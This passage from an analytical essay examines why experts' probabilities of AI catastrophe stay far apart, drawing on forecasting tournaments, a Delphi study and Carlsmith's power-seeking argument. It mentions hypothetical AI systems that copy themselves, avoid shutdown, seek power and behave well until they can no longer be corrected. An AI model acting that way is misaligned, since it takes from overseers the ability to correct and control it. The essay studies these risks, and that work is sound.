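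Even this small change may have had little to do with the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4, which they could have learned without the debate. Some movement towards the middle would also be likely without any discussion, because the organisers chose people with extreme views. If a person's answer varies a little from week to week, someone picked for an unusually high answer will tend to give a lower one next time. All 22 participants took part in the debate, so there was no comparison group that forecast twice without debating, which would have shown how large this effect was.

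Rosenberg and colleagues also checked whether the two sides had misunderstood each other's arguments. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in follow-up surveys. That counts against Alexander's explanation, at least for these 22 people, who had each spent 25 to 100 hours on the topic. It is less clear how typical they were, because the 250-fold gap at the start resulted from how the organisers recruited. A random sample of AI researchers would probably contain many people between the two camps.

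### What would change their minds

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, short-term questions whose answers were likely to change each group's probability of catastrophe the most. Most would resolve by 2030, and the answers could bring the two sides closer or push them further apart. For each candidate question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened and if it didn't.

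For someone who follows the rules of probability, the current probability of catastrophe has to equal the average of the probabilities they would hold if an event did or didn't happen, weighted by the chance of each outcome. In one of the study's illustrations, a concerned person starts at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. If the event happens, this person's probability of catastrophe falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the probability rises to 29.7%. The weighted average, 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%, is 25%. Such a person can expect to change their mind, but can't expect to move up or down on average, because they would have moved already.

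This makes it hard to find a crux that would narrow the gap. Suppose the event is that testers discover AI systems with certain dangerous abilities by 2030, and B and E answer as follows:

| | Chance of the discovery | Catastrophe if it is made | Catastrophe if it isn't | Catastrophe now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 20% | 0.4% | 0.025% | 0.1% |
| E | 80% | 30% | 5% | 25% |

The gap between B and E is now 24.9 points. It would grow to 29.6 points if testers made the discovery and shrink to about 5 points if they did not. An onlooker who thought the two outcomes equally likely would expect a gap of 17.3 points, nearly a third less than today's. The expected gap shrinks this much only because B and E differ so widely on how likely the discovery is. If B, E and the onlooker all gave it an 80% chance, the expected gap would still be 24.9 points, whatever sensible numbers B and E chose for the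 two outcomes, as long as B's stayed below E's. Near-term questions on which the two sides already agree, like many of those in the tournament, therefore can't be expected to narrow the gap much.

The real cruxes were much weaker than the invented one. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would reduce the gap in expectation from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. But at least half the participants in each group had a question whose answer would be at least 5–10% as informative to them as knowing for certain whether AI would cause the catastrophe.

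Those personal questions were mostly different on the two sides, so evidence that changed one side's views would often not change the other's. The concerned participants would learn most from progress, or the lack of it, in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics, who were rarely persuaded by theory, wanted to see whether lethal technologies appeared and whether AI systems tried to gain power. Some popular subjects of debate, including AI's near-term effects on the economy, were poor cruxes for both sides. One of the more informative questions for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to reflect trust in the peers' reasoning than a wish to fit in, but they did not separate the two.

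The METR question is worded ambiguously enough that two people could watch the same test in 2030 and disagree about whether the crux had resolved. One reader of the results asked what it means for an AI system to avoid being deactivated. It could mean renting space from several cloud companies and restarting a copy whenever someone deletes one, or it could mean breaking into secure computing clusters, which would be far harder.

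### A near agreement over a thousand years

The 22 participants also answered a broader question, about severe harm from AI at any time in the next thousand years. It covered extinction, a fall of half in the human population caused by AI systems with the wrong goals, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The median sceptic gave 30% and the median concerned participant 40%. The two groups' medians differed by a factor of 1.3 on this question, compared with 167 for 2100.

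The sceptics' estimate rose from 0.12% to 30% because the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms, not because anyone had been persuaded. The organisers changed both at once, so it is unclear which mattered more. The reader who queried the METR question thought that extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. If the sceptics agreed, the wider definition would account for a factor of 5 in the rise, and the longer period for the remaining factor of 50.

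Other answers also suggest that the two groups disagree about timing. The sceptics gave a 90% probability, and the concerned participants 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. It is unclear whether people who follow the advice of loyal AI systems count as displaced, but this ambiguity alone can't explain a gap of 405 years.

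The near agreement over a thousand years is of little practical use to a government planning to 2050, but it does show that the sceptics weren't dismissing the subject. One of them said that "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of mass death called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

### Three rounds with 272 experts

Both of those projects relied on open argument, in which confident or well-known people can dominate. The Delphi method keeps answers anonymous to prevent this. Saeri and colleagues used it between September and November 2025 with 272 people from 37 countries, each with at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The group included AI researchers and specialists in governance, security and ethics. Each person rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people qualified to rate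 each risk.

In the first round, the experts gave ratings and could add reasons. In the second and third, they saw charts of everyone's ratings and the anonymous comments, and could revise their own ratings. For at least some questions, they also saw an AI-written summary of the comments. Each new survey came with their earlier answers filled in, which saved them work but also made it easiest to leave a number unchanged. In all, 214 people (79%) completed the three rounds.

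For most AI risks, the experts agreed that developers of general-purpose AI bore a high or primary responsibility for dealing with them. They also mostly agreed that AI users and affected members of the public were highly vulnerable. They rated responsibility and vulnerability on five-point scales, and a rating counted as a consensus if at least 90% of answers lay within one point of the median and enough of them fell exactly on it. The main text sets that second requirement at more than 60% of answers and the supplement at more than 50%.

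Consensus was much more common at the ends of the scale. The experts reached it on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference comes from the supplement's rule for consensus. A median of 5 on a five-point scale means that about half the answers are 5s, which almost meets the requirement, whereas a median of 3 can occur with hardly any 3s.

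Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to divide 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did not test these answers for consensus because they judged that a rule designed for single ratings would not suit whole distributions. They report that expected severity clustered around "substantial", the middle level, but that the experts diverged sharply on the probability of catastrophic harm.

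For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the experts' mean probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 was 21.5%, with a 95% interval for that mean of 16.9% to 26.4%. If all 120 experts who claimed knowledge of this risk answered, that interval implies a standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically fall from the mean, of about 27 percentage points. Because probabilities can't fall below zero, a standard deviation larger than the mean suggests many low answers and a smaller number of very high ones.

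The experts' written comments also show disagreement. An expert on discrimination by AI systems put 70% on substantial harm, 30% on severe harm and so 0% on catastrophe, while the panel's mean probability of catastrophe was above 5% for all 24 risks. Some experts feared that AI systems that pursue their own goals could cause a rapid catastrophe, and others found the whole idea implausible with current designs. The panel also disagreed about priorities. When all 272 experts chose up to three risks that worried them most, only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

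A consensus in November doesn't show that the experts' answers had converged since September, because they might have agreed from the start. Some Delphi studies use a rule based on how much answers change between rounds. Saeri and colleagues considered one but decided against it because it would have been less transparent to report and harder for readers to interpret. The supplement's example of feedback on severity comes from the third round only, so the experts may have had just one chance to revise their probabilities of catastrophe after seeing other people's. The study is good evidence that the experts still disagreed widely about catastrophe after three rounds, but it is weak evidence about whether the rounds reduced that disagreement. The data are public, so someone could compare the rounds directly.

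The researchers suggest methods such as adversarial collaboration for the disagreements that remained. The 2023 project gives little reason to expect that this would bring the probabilities closer together, though it might show more clearly why they differ.

### Experts who forecast without debating

The 339 experts on *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* explain their answers but don't try to persuade one another, which makes the panel a useful comparison with groups that debate. It began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. Its median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of work hours in the United States by 2030 and to use 7% of the country's electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes wide disagreement over the speed and size of such effects.

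The panel's organisers found that roughly half of the total variation in the forecasts came from uncertainty within each expert, who may think that 10% and 25% are both quite possible. The rest came from disagreement between experts, whose central estimates differ.

For example, suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 12% of work hours and another expects 24%, each with a standard deviation of 6 points. The variance within each expert is 6², or 36. Each estimate is 6 points from their average of 18%, so the variance between the experts is also 36. If a discussion brought both to 18% but left them as unsure as before, the total variance would halve from 72 to 36. The standard deviation would fall only from 8.5 points to 6, so most of the uncertainty would remain even though the experts agreed completely.

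The even split does not carry over to catastrophe. An event with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the five-member panel's mean of 6.2% gives a total variance of 0.058. Disagreement between the experts contributes 0.009 of that, or about 16%. The 2,500-fold difference between A and E looks minor by this measure because variance depends on differences in percentage points, and most of the panel's answers are close to zero. Variance is therefore a better measure of disagreement about electricity use and work hours than about rare disasters.

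### Learning or conformity

A panel's answers may converge because its members learned from one another, or merely because they moved towards the median. Suppose A to E see that their median is 1% and each moves halfway towards it on the logarithmic scale. Their answers become 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 2.2% and 5%. The spread has halved, from 3.4 factors of ten to 1.7, though nobody has heard an argument. If the organiser had misprinted the median as 10%, they would all have moved towards 10% instead.

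The spread can also shrink because people drop out. If E leaves, the highest and lowest remaining answers differ by a factor of 500 instead of 2,500, and the mean falls from 6.2% to 1.5%, even though no one has changed their mind. More than a fifth of the 272 experts did not complete all three Delphi rounds, so a fall in spread would need checking against the answers of those who did.

In a 1999 review of experiments, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that answers usually draw together over the rounds of a Delphi study, but that this is poor evidence of real agreement. They cite research in which people with extreme views were more likely to drop out, and experiments in which false feedback pulled panellists towards the wrong answer. They also found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate individuals in most of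 the studies that compared them. One explanation is that people who know more tend to keep their answers while people who know less move towards them, so the group's answer becomes more accurate as the range narrows.

Most of those experiments used questions whose answers the experimenters could look up, so they could tell whether the people who held firm were right. Nobody can do that for a catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between the tournament participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk, so accuracy on nearer events doesn't identify who should hold firm either. If a future panel converged on 2%, it would be hard to know whether its members had pooled their knowledge or given in to one another's persistence.

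The same uncertainty applies when a panel's estimates stay far apart, since people who don't change their numbers may have good private reasons or may just be stubborn. Karger and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They find the tournament's result less puzzling if participants were looking for support for what they already believed than if they were carefully weighing evidence about the distant future.

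### How far the pattern is established

Experts' probabilities of AI catastrophe can stay far apart after long discussion. The tournament and the 2023 collaboration both found this, using different formats, and the Delphi study found sharp disagreement after three rounds in a much larger and more varied group of experts. The AI experts in the tournament differed among themselves by a factor of about a thousand, so the disagreement isn't only between specialists and generalists.

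The claim that discussion has almost no effect is less well supported. It rests mainly on two projects by the same institute, with several of the same researchers, and the more thorough one had 22 participants chosen for their disagreement. Both were finished by mid-2023. Participants today would have three more years of evidence about what AI systems can do, and the sceptics in the collaboration had said that such evidence would sway them more than theory. Repeating the exercise today with a randomly chosen panel and a comparison group that forecasts twice without discussion would be a much stronger test.

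The evidence that experts agree on scenarios is less direct than the evidence that they disagree on probabilities. Responses to the thousand-year question come closest to showing both in the same people. The two sides gave similar probabilities that AI would eventually do severe harm, but their probabilities that it would cause an existential catastrophe this century differed by a factor of 167. But severe harm covers a broad class of outcomes, and the 22 participants might still have disagreed about how any of them would come about.

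## Why experts who accept the same scenario give different probabilities

Two experts can agree on each step of how an AI takeover might unfold and still give it probabilities that differ by a factor of thousands. Some of that gap comes from multiplication. If a catastrophe requires six steps, its probability is the product of six probabilities. An expert who gives every step 80% arrives at 26%, one who gives 50% arrives at 1.6%, and one who gives 20% arrives at 0.0064%. The highest and lowest of these estimates differ by a factor of 4 on each step and 4,096 on the outcome.

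Disagreements on separate steps can also partly cancel. Suppose half of a large panel gives each of six steps 80% and the other half gives it 20%. If people's answers to different steps are unrelated, most people will give a mixture of high and low answers, and a typical total will lie within a factor of about 5.5 of the middle value, 0.41%. If the same people give the high answer every time, every total will be 64 times higher or lower than the middle value. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that multiplying many values with independent errors tends to produce results spread over many factors of ten. The results spread further if some people are generally more worried than others.

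Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps gives the correct total only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each stage of the contest. Trump won the nomination, and titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was overlooking that a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next. Two experts who agree about every step in isolation can therefore disagree about the total if only one of them adjusts for the earlier steps.

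### Six premises, fourteen sets of numbers

In 2021 Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, set out a chain of this kind for AI systems that seek power. It runs to 2070 and has six premises:

- Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand their strategic situation and outperform skilled people at important tasks.
- Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and use such systems.
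- Alignment difficulty: systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to use.
- High-impact failures: some systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage, on the order of $1 trillion.
- Disempowerment: the power-seeking grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost control.
- Catastrophe: that loss of control is an existential catastrophe.

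Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own numbers, and twelve of them agreed to publish their reviews. They included philosophers, forecasters and AI safety researchers. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, and Carlsmith discusses their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

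| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | – | 95% | – | – | – | Over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
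| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
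| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Over 99% | 50% | – | Over 80% | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | Below 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Soares regrouped the premises, giving 95% to a version of alignment difficulty and 95% to a catastrophe following from it. His overall probability is nearly four million times Thorstad's.

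Garfinkel and Lifland's overall probabilities differ by a factor of 74 because ordinary disagreements about individual premises compound. Their largest difference on any premise is a factor of 5, on alignment difficulty, and they barely differ on incentives.

Nine of the reviewers answered all six premises, so we can calculate how much each premise contributes to the spread. The logarithms of a reviewer's six answers add up to the logarithm of their product. A premise's share of the spread is therefore the covariance of its logarithm with that sum, divided by the variance of the sum. For Kokotajlo, the calculation uses the product of his answers, 44%, not the 65% he gave as his overall figure.

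| Premise | Share of the spread, all nine | Share without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 1% | 20% |
| Incentives | 9% | 2% |
| Alignment difficulty | 48% | 25% |
| High-impact failures | 6% | 17% |
| Disempowerment | 36% | 25% |
| Catastrophe | Under 1% | 11% |

Two of Thorstad's answers account for most of the spread among the nine experts. He wanted a more positive argument for the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power, and he doubted that any loss of human control would be permanent. Among the other eight, no single premise accounts for most of the spread. Those who gave a high probability for one premise also tended to give high probabilities for the others, so the variance of the logarithms of their overall probabilities is about twice what it would be if their answers to different premises were unrelated.

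The superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith mostly about what happens after something goes wrong. Their medians for his first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, so they were more convinced than he was that people will build the systems he describes and find them hard to make safe. Their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%.

Carlsmith thinks correction is quite possible. A serious failure could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in the United States. But he says correction could fail if AI capabilities grew too fast for anyone to learn from early failures, if cautious developers lost ground to reckless ones, or if a system with long-term goals behaved well until it could no longer be corrected. The superforecasters evidently gave these possibilities less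 weight. They gave disempowerment a probability of 5%, compared with his 40%, and no past case can show who is closer to the truth.

One person's estimate can change substantially even when the argument stays the same. According to *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of the argument, Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10% a year later. A relative increase of only 15% in the probability of each of the first five premises, such as from 40% to 46%, is enough to double the original estimate.

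The probabilities that Carlsmith's reviewers gave for each step are better evidence about why experts disagree than factors that someone else fits to a total afterwards. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses four factors to build scenarios that match public estimates from 0% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). It describes the factors as rough guesses only vaguely linked to those people's arguments. Many combinations of factors give the same total (four factors of 84% give about 50%, for example), so the fit can't show where any two of these people disagree. Carlsmith's reviewers chose their own number for each step, though some may have adjusted them to reach a total they already had in mind. They were also invited to review, so the spread among them is not an estimate of the spread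 among AI experts in general.

### Steps to disaster or steps to safety

Some reviewers objected to treating catastrophe as the end of a chain of steps. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agrees that the risk is at least 5% but finds that number much too low. He thinks survival is the outcome that requires a series of things to go right. Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, argues that listing the steps to catastrophe may bias readers towards low estimates, and that it would be better to ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe was extremely unlikely.

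Experts' probabilities can differ widely depending on whether they think catastrophe or survival is the default outcome. An expert who thinks catastrophe requires six steps, each with an 80% chance, multiplies those chances and gets a 26% probability of catastrophe. An expert who applies the same rule and numbers to six steps required for survival gets a 26% probability of survival, and therefore a 74% probability of catastrophe.

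Rosenberg and colleagues found that three of the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration named the number of steps needed for extinction as their main disagreement with the concerned participants. One concerned participant called the sceptics' approach "default-success" and their own "default-failure". Both sides agreed that long chains of specific outcomes are unlikely, but they drew opposite conclusions from this.

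The experts also differed in how much they trusted theoretical arguments. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% if an argument about power-seeking AI is sound, and 0.1% otherwise. Someone who thinks the argument has an even chance of being sound arrives at 25%. Someone who gives it a 1% chance, because most arguments of that length about the future turn out wrong, arrives at 0.6%. The second person can reach this estimate without finding a specific flaw in the argument, which may be why concerned readers who ask sceptics for a refutation often hear only that the distant future is hard to predict.

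One of the collaboration's questions comes close to testing this difference. Participants considered whether researchers would find, by 2030, a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it would expect to work. The median participant on each side gave this a 5% chance. If it happened, the median concerned participant's probability of existential catastrophe would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would not change. But a panel chosen by the concerned side would decide whether the solution counted, so the sceptics may have distrusted the panel as much as the theory.

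### Which past events to compare AI with

A forecaster who can't count past cases of an event usually looks for a reference class, a set of similar events whose outcomes are known. For powerful AI, that class could be past technologies or past encounters between species. The sceptics in the collaboration tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and some recalled the Y2K bug, a computer fault that many people wrongly expected to cause disaster in 2000. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on their continents.

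The choice of reference class can affect an expert's probability more than any later argument. Suppose one expert counts 100 major technologies, none of which wiped out its makers, and another counts 40 species that met a far more capable one, of which 10 died out. Both apply the rule of succession, which estimates the probability of disaster as (disasters + 1) / (cases + 2). The first gets 1/102, or about 1%, and the second gets 11/42, or about 26%. These counts are invented, but they produce roughly the gap between C and E in the hypothetical panel before either expert has considered anything specific to AI.

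Neither earlier technologies nor mammals displaced by humans are a good reference class for AI, because no earlier technology made its own plans and no mammal designed the humans who displaced it. Rosenberg and colleagues report that both sides accepted the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. They disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, or that humans would go on living safely beside something more intelligent.

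*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found a similar division in a survey of 111 people with postgraduate experience or publications in AI. Field describes two clusters of belief. In one, AI is a controllable tool, like other software, and future systems will have no goals of their own and can be switched off if they misbehave. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent, more like a species, and will develop drives for self-preservation and control on its own. "Clusters" may be too strong a word, because Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

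The evidence that reference classes cause the disagreement is fairly weak. It consists of the reasons people gave and correlations among their beliefs. Someone who already feels that the risk is small may choose past technologies as a reference class because they support that feeling. A better test would randomly assign each forecaster a reference class and measure how far their probabilities moved.

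### Different readings of the same words

Experts give different probabilities partly because they disagree about what the question means. The clearest case is Carlsmith's sixth premise, that a permanent loss of human control would be an existential catastrophe if it happened. He gave it 95%, the superforecasters 40% and Aschenbrenner 50%. Aschenbrenner thought the values of AI systems that escaped correction would probably be only subtly wrong, and might be better than human ones. Carlsmith was less inclined to defer to the superforecasters on this premise because he regards it as substantially a matter of philosophy and ethics. If they had also given it 95%, the product of their medians would have been 0.5% instead of 0.2%.

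Technical terms also caused problems. One superforecaster gave different forecasts for two definitions of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them. The anonymous computer scientist's answer to the sixth premise was so low that the compiled table marks it as a possible misreading. As a group, the superforecasters gave the systems in the first premise an 80% chance by 2070, but gave AGI only 40%. The two definitions differ, but Carlsmith was unsure whether they differ enough to justify that gap.

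Small changes of wording can also make a doubtful claim easy to accept. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) follows Carlsmith's argument closely, but its third premise is that some capable AI systems will develop goals misaligned with human goals. One badly trained system would be enough to make that true. Carlsmith's version compares how hard it is to build two kinds of system. A reader could sensibly give 95% to the review's version and 40% to Carlsmith's. If two readers each rated a different version and thought they were rating the same claim, they would appear to disagree by more than a factor of two.

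Misreadings of this size can explain some of the differences among the middle reviewers, but not Thorstad's total, which would still be more than 200,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's if the sixth premise were removed.

### Who becomes an expert on AI risk

People who think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe have more reason to work on preventing it than people who find the idea far-fetched, who usually work on something else. A survey of AI safety specialists therefore mostly samples people who found the case convincing before they entered the field.

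A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 1,000 people study the arguments and reach probabilities spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 0.01% to 100%. Their median is 1%. If only those at 5% or above make the subject their career, about 325 remain, and their median is 22%. The specialists' median is 22 times the full group's, even though the specialists have no extra information.

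In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine people allowed the organisers to publish their answers.

| Measure | Answer |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% |
| Lower quartile | 14% |
| Median | 25% |
| Mean | 34% |
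| Upper quartile | 50% |
| Highest | 95% |

Nobody in this group answered below 5%, whereas the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament was 0.38%. The summit's question was broader, covering every cause and counting disempowerment as well as extinction, but how respondents were selected very probably explains part of the difference. One critic of the survey objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their sympathy with a particular set of ideas, then promoted memos arguing for some of those ideas.

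Selection brought the answers closer together than in most groups, but the respondents still disagreed. The highest probability was 19 times the lowest, and the corresponding odds, 19 to 1 and 1 to 19, differed by a factor of 361. They disagreed this much even though they have overlapping social circles and read much of the same work. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timing is associated with about 6% of the variation. Definitions may account for more. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment a significant possibility, and another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

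Field's survey asked respondents to rate the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. However, safety researchers made up only 9% of respondents, their averages are all consistent with a group of just seven people, and most of these researchers came through a single fellowship in Cambridge.

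The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that explaining such concepts would improve the debate. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so their concern may partly explain their familiarity. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration studied the subject for weeks, but their probabilities hardly rose.

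Selection explains differences between groups better than differences between individuals. It can explain why a conference of safety researchers has a higher median estimate than a panel of superforecasters, but not why two people at the same conference answer 5% and 95%.

### Why rational people are supposed to agree

There is a mathematical reason to find lasting disagreement strange. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people cannot "agree to disagree" about a probability if they meet three conditions:

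- Common prior: before either learned anything private, they gave every possibility the same probability.
- Bayesian updating: each has revised that prior by the rules of probability, using whatever they have learned since.
- Common knowledge: each knows the other's current probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

Two people, B and E, start with the same prior. In the notation of the textbook *Game Theory* (2015), if it is common knowledge that B's probability for an event is p and E's is q, then p = q. The proof uses the set of all situations consistent with what is common knowledge. B's probability is p whatever B privately knows within that set, so B's average over the whole set is p. By the same reasoning, E's average is q. Both averages use the same prior over the same set, so p = q.

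Suppose B and E both start at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. B then sees private evidence that divides the odds by ten, to about 0.1%, and E sees different private evidence that multiplies them by 33, to 25%. When they announce these numbers, each can work out how strong the other's evidence must have been. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, given whether the catastrophe will happen, both should move to the combined odds of 1 to 30, or 3.2%. They would agree after one exchange, without discussing AI.

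*Game Theory* gives an example in which two people hold different probabilities and both know it, but the theorem does not apply because their disagreement is not yet common knowledge. However, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that two people can quickly come close to agreement just by repeatedly stating their estimates in turn, each taking account of what the other has just said.

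Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two people with a common prior can agree to within ε, with high probability, by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. For agreement to within 5 percentage points, 1/ε² is 400, but that distance is too coarse for small risks, since 0.1% and 4% would count as agreement. For a tenth of a percentage point, 1/ε² is a million. Even so, eight weeks of argument should have brought people who met Aumann's conditions much closer together than 0.12% and 20%.

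### Which condition fails

The most worried participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, so the group probably lacked common knowledge of one another's views. A lack of common knowledge is a poorer explanation for the disagreement in the 2023 collaboration, whose participants discussed one another's forecasts.

Of Aumann's assumptions, the common prior is the most likely to fail. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call the assumption of identical priors problematic and note that disagreements often persist after people have shared all the facts that are obviously relevant and easy to communicate. Rosenberg and colleagues likewise attribute their participants' disagreement to different starting priors and the lack of much new evidence from discussion. A prior in Aumann's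 sense includes a person's views on how evidence bears on each possibility, so it covers their choice of reference class, their trust in long arguments and their assumption about what happens by default.

If B started at 0.1% and E at 25%, and neither has any private evidence, neither learns anything from hearing the other's probability. New evidence may not bring them closer either. Suppose both see a result that they agree is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. B's odds rise from 1:999 to 3:999, a probability of about 0.3%, and E's rise from 1:3 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. Both have updated correctly by Bayes' rule, but E's odds are still 333 times B's, and the gap in percentage points has roughly doubled.

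Aumann's theorem also requires each person to believe that the other is reasoning properly, and this condition seems to have failed too. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how informative it would be if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk by 2030. This was the second most informative question for the concerned group, but it had no value for the median sceptic.

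### Different priors or stubbornness

The less flattering explanation is that people don't like changing their minds. The tournament's organisers leaned towards this explanation, and the collaboration's figures can support it. If we treat each group's median as one person's view and measure it in log-odds, the concerned group moved 5% of the way towards the sceptics, and the sceptics moved 3% of the way towards the concerned group. These shifts include changes that participants attributed to outside news rather than the debate. People who regarded their opponents as equally good judges would have met near the middle, at a probability of about 1.8%.

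A small movement is not in itself irrational, however. Carlsmith says the superforecasters' 1% changed his view only somewhat because their written arguments had not persuaded him much, he was unsure how far to trust their record on distant events, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people giving lower numbers than he does. People learn little from disagreement they already expected. He still accepted that he had to move a little, because a higher number from the superforecasters would have raised his estimate. He also suspected that the dispute was mostly about how much weight to give each consideration, which is harder to argue about than whether it matters.

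Giving the other side's judgment no weight is harder to defend, since neither camp has a record of forecasting existential catastrophes. "Different priors" can also become an excuse, because a person can describe any refusal to change an estimate as a prior. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that personality and social incentives, along with knowledge and training, may shape which style of reasoning people prefer.

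The tournament is a poor test of either explanation if its participants barely debated. One of them, commenting on *Superforecasting the premises*, recalled hardly any arguing in their own subgroup. The collaboration is a better test. Its results fit different priors better than stubbornness alone, because some of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts in response to outside events.

In 2030 there will be a better test of whether the participants disagree because their priors differ or because they are stubborn, since they stated in advance how they would respond to particular events. On the METR question, the median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if testers found the dangerous abilities, and the median concerned participant would lower theirs from 25% to 22.8% if testers did not. If the cause is different priors, participants should revise their estimates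 roughly as they said they would, whereas merely stubborn participants will tend to find reasons not to.

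## How to ask experts for a probability

The form of a question can change a group's median far more than months of argument did in the tournament or the 2023 collaboration. The clearest evidence comes from a side experiment that the tournament's organisers ran with 912 college graduates. They first asked for percentages. In a follow-up survey, they showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The examples included tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

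| Event by 2100 | Median when asked for a percentage | Median when asked for 1 in X | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The experiment's figure of 1 in 30 million is for extinction from AI, though some summaries give it as the figure for extinction from any cause.

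The second set of answers isn't obviously better than the first. A chance of 1 in 15 million by 2100 is about 1 in 1.2 billion a year, whereas mammal species typically last around a million years, which suggests a yearly risk of roughly 1 in a million. The answer is also just below the 1 in 10 million in the presidential example, so the examples may have pulled people towards very small numbers. Percentages could have the opposite effect, since someone who thinks in whole percentages can't go below 1% without answering zero.

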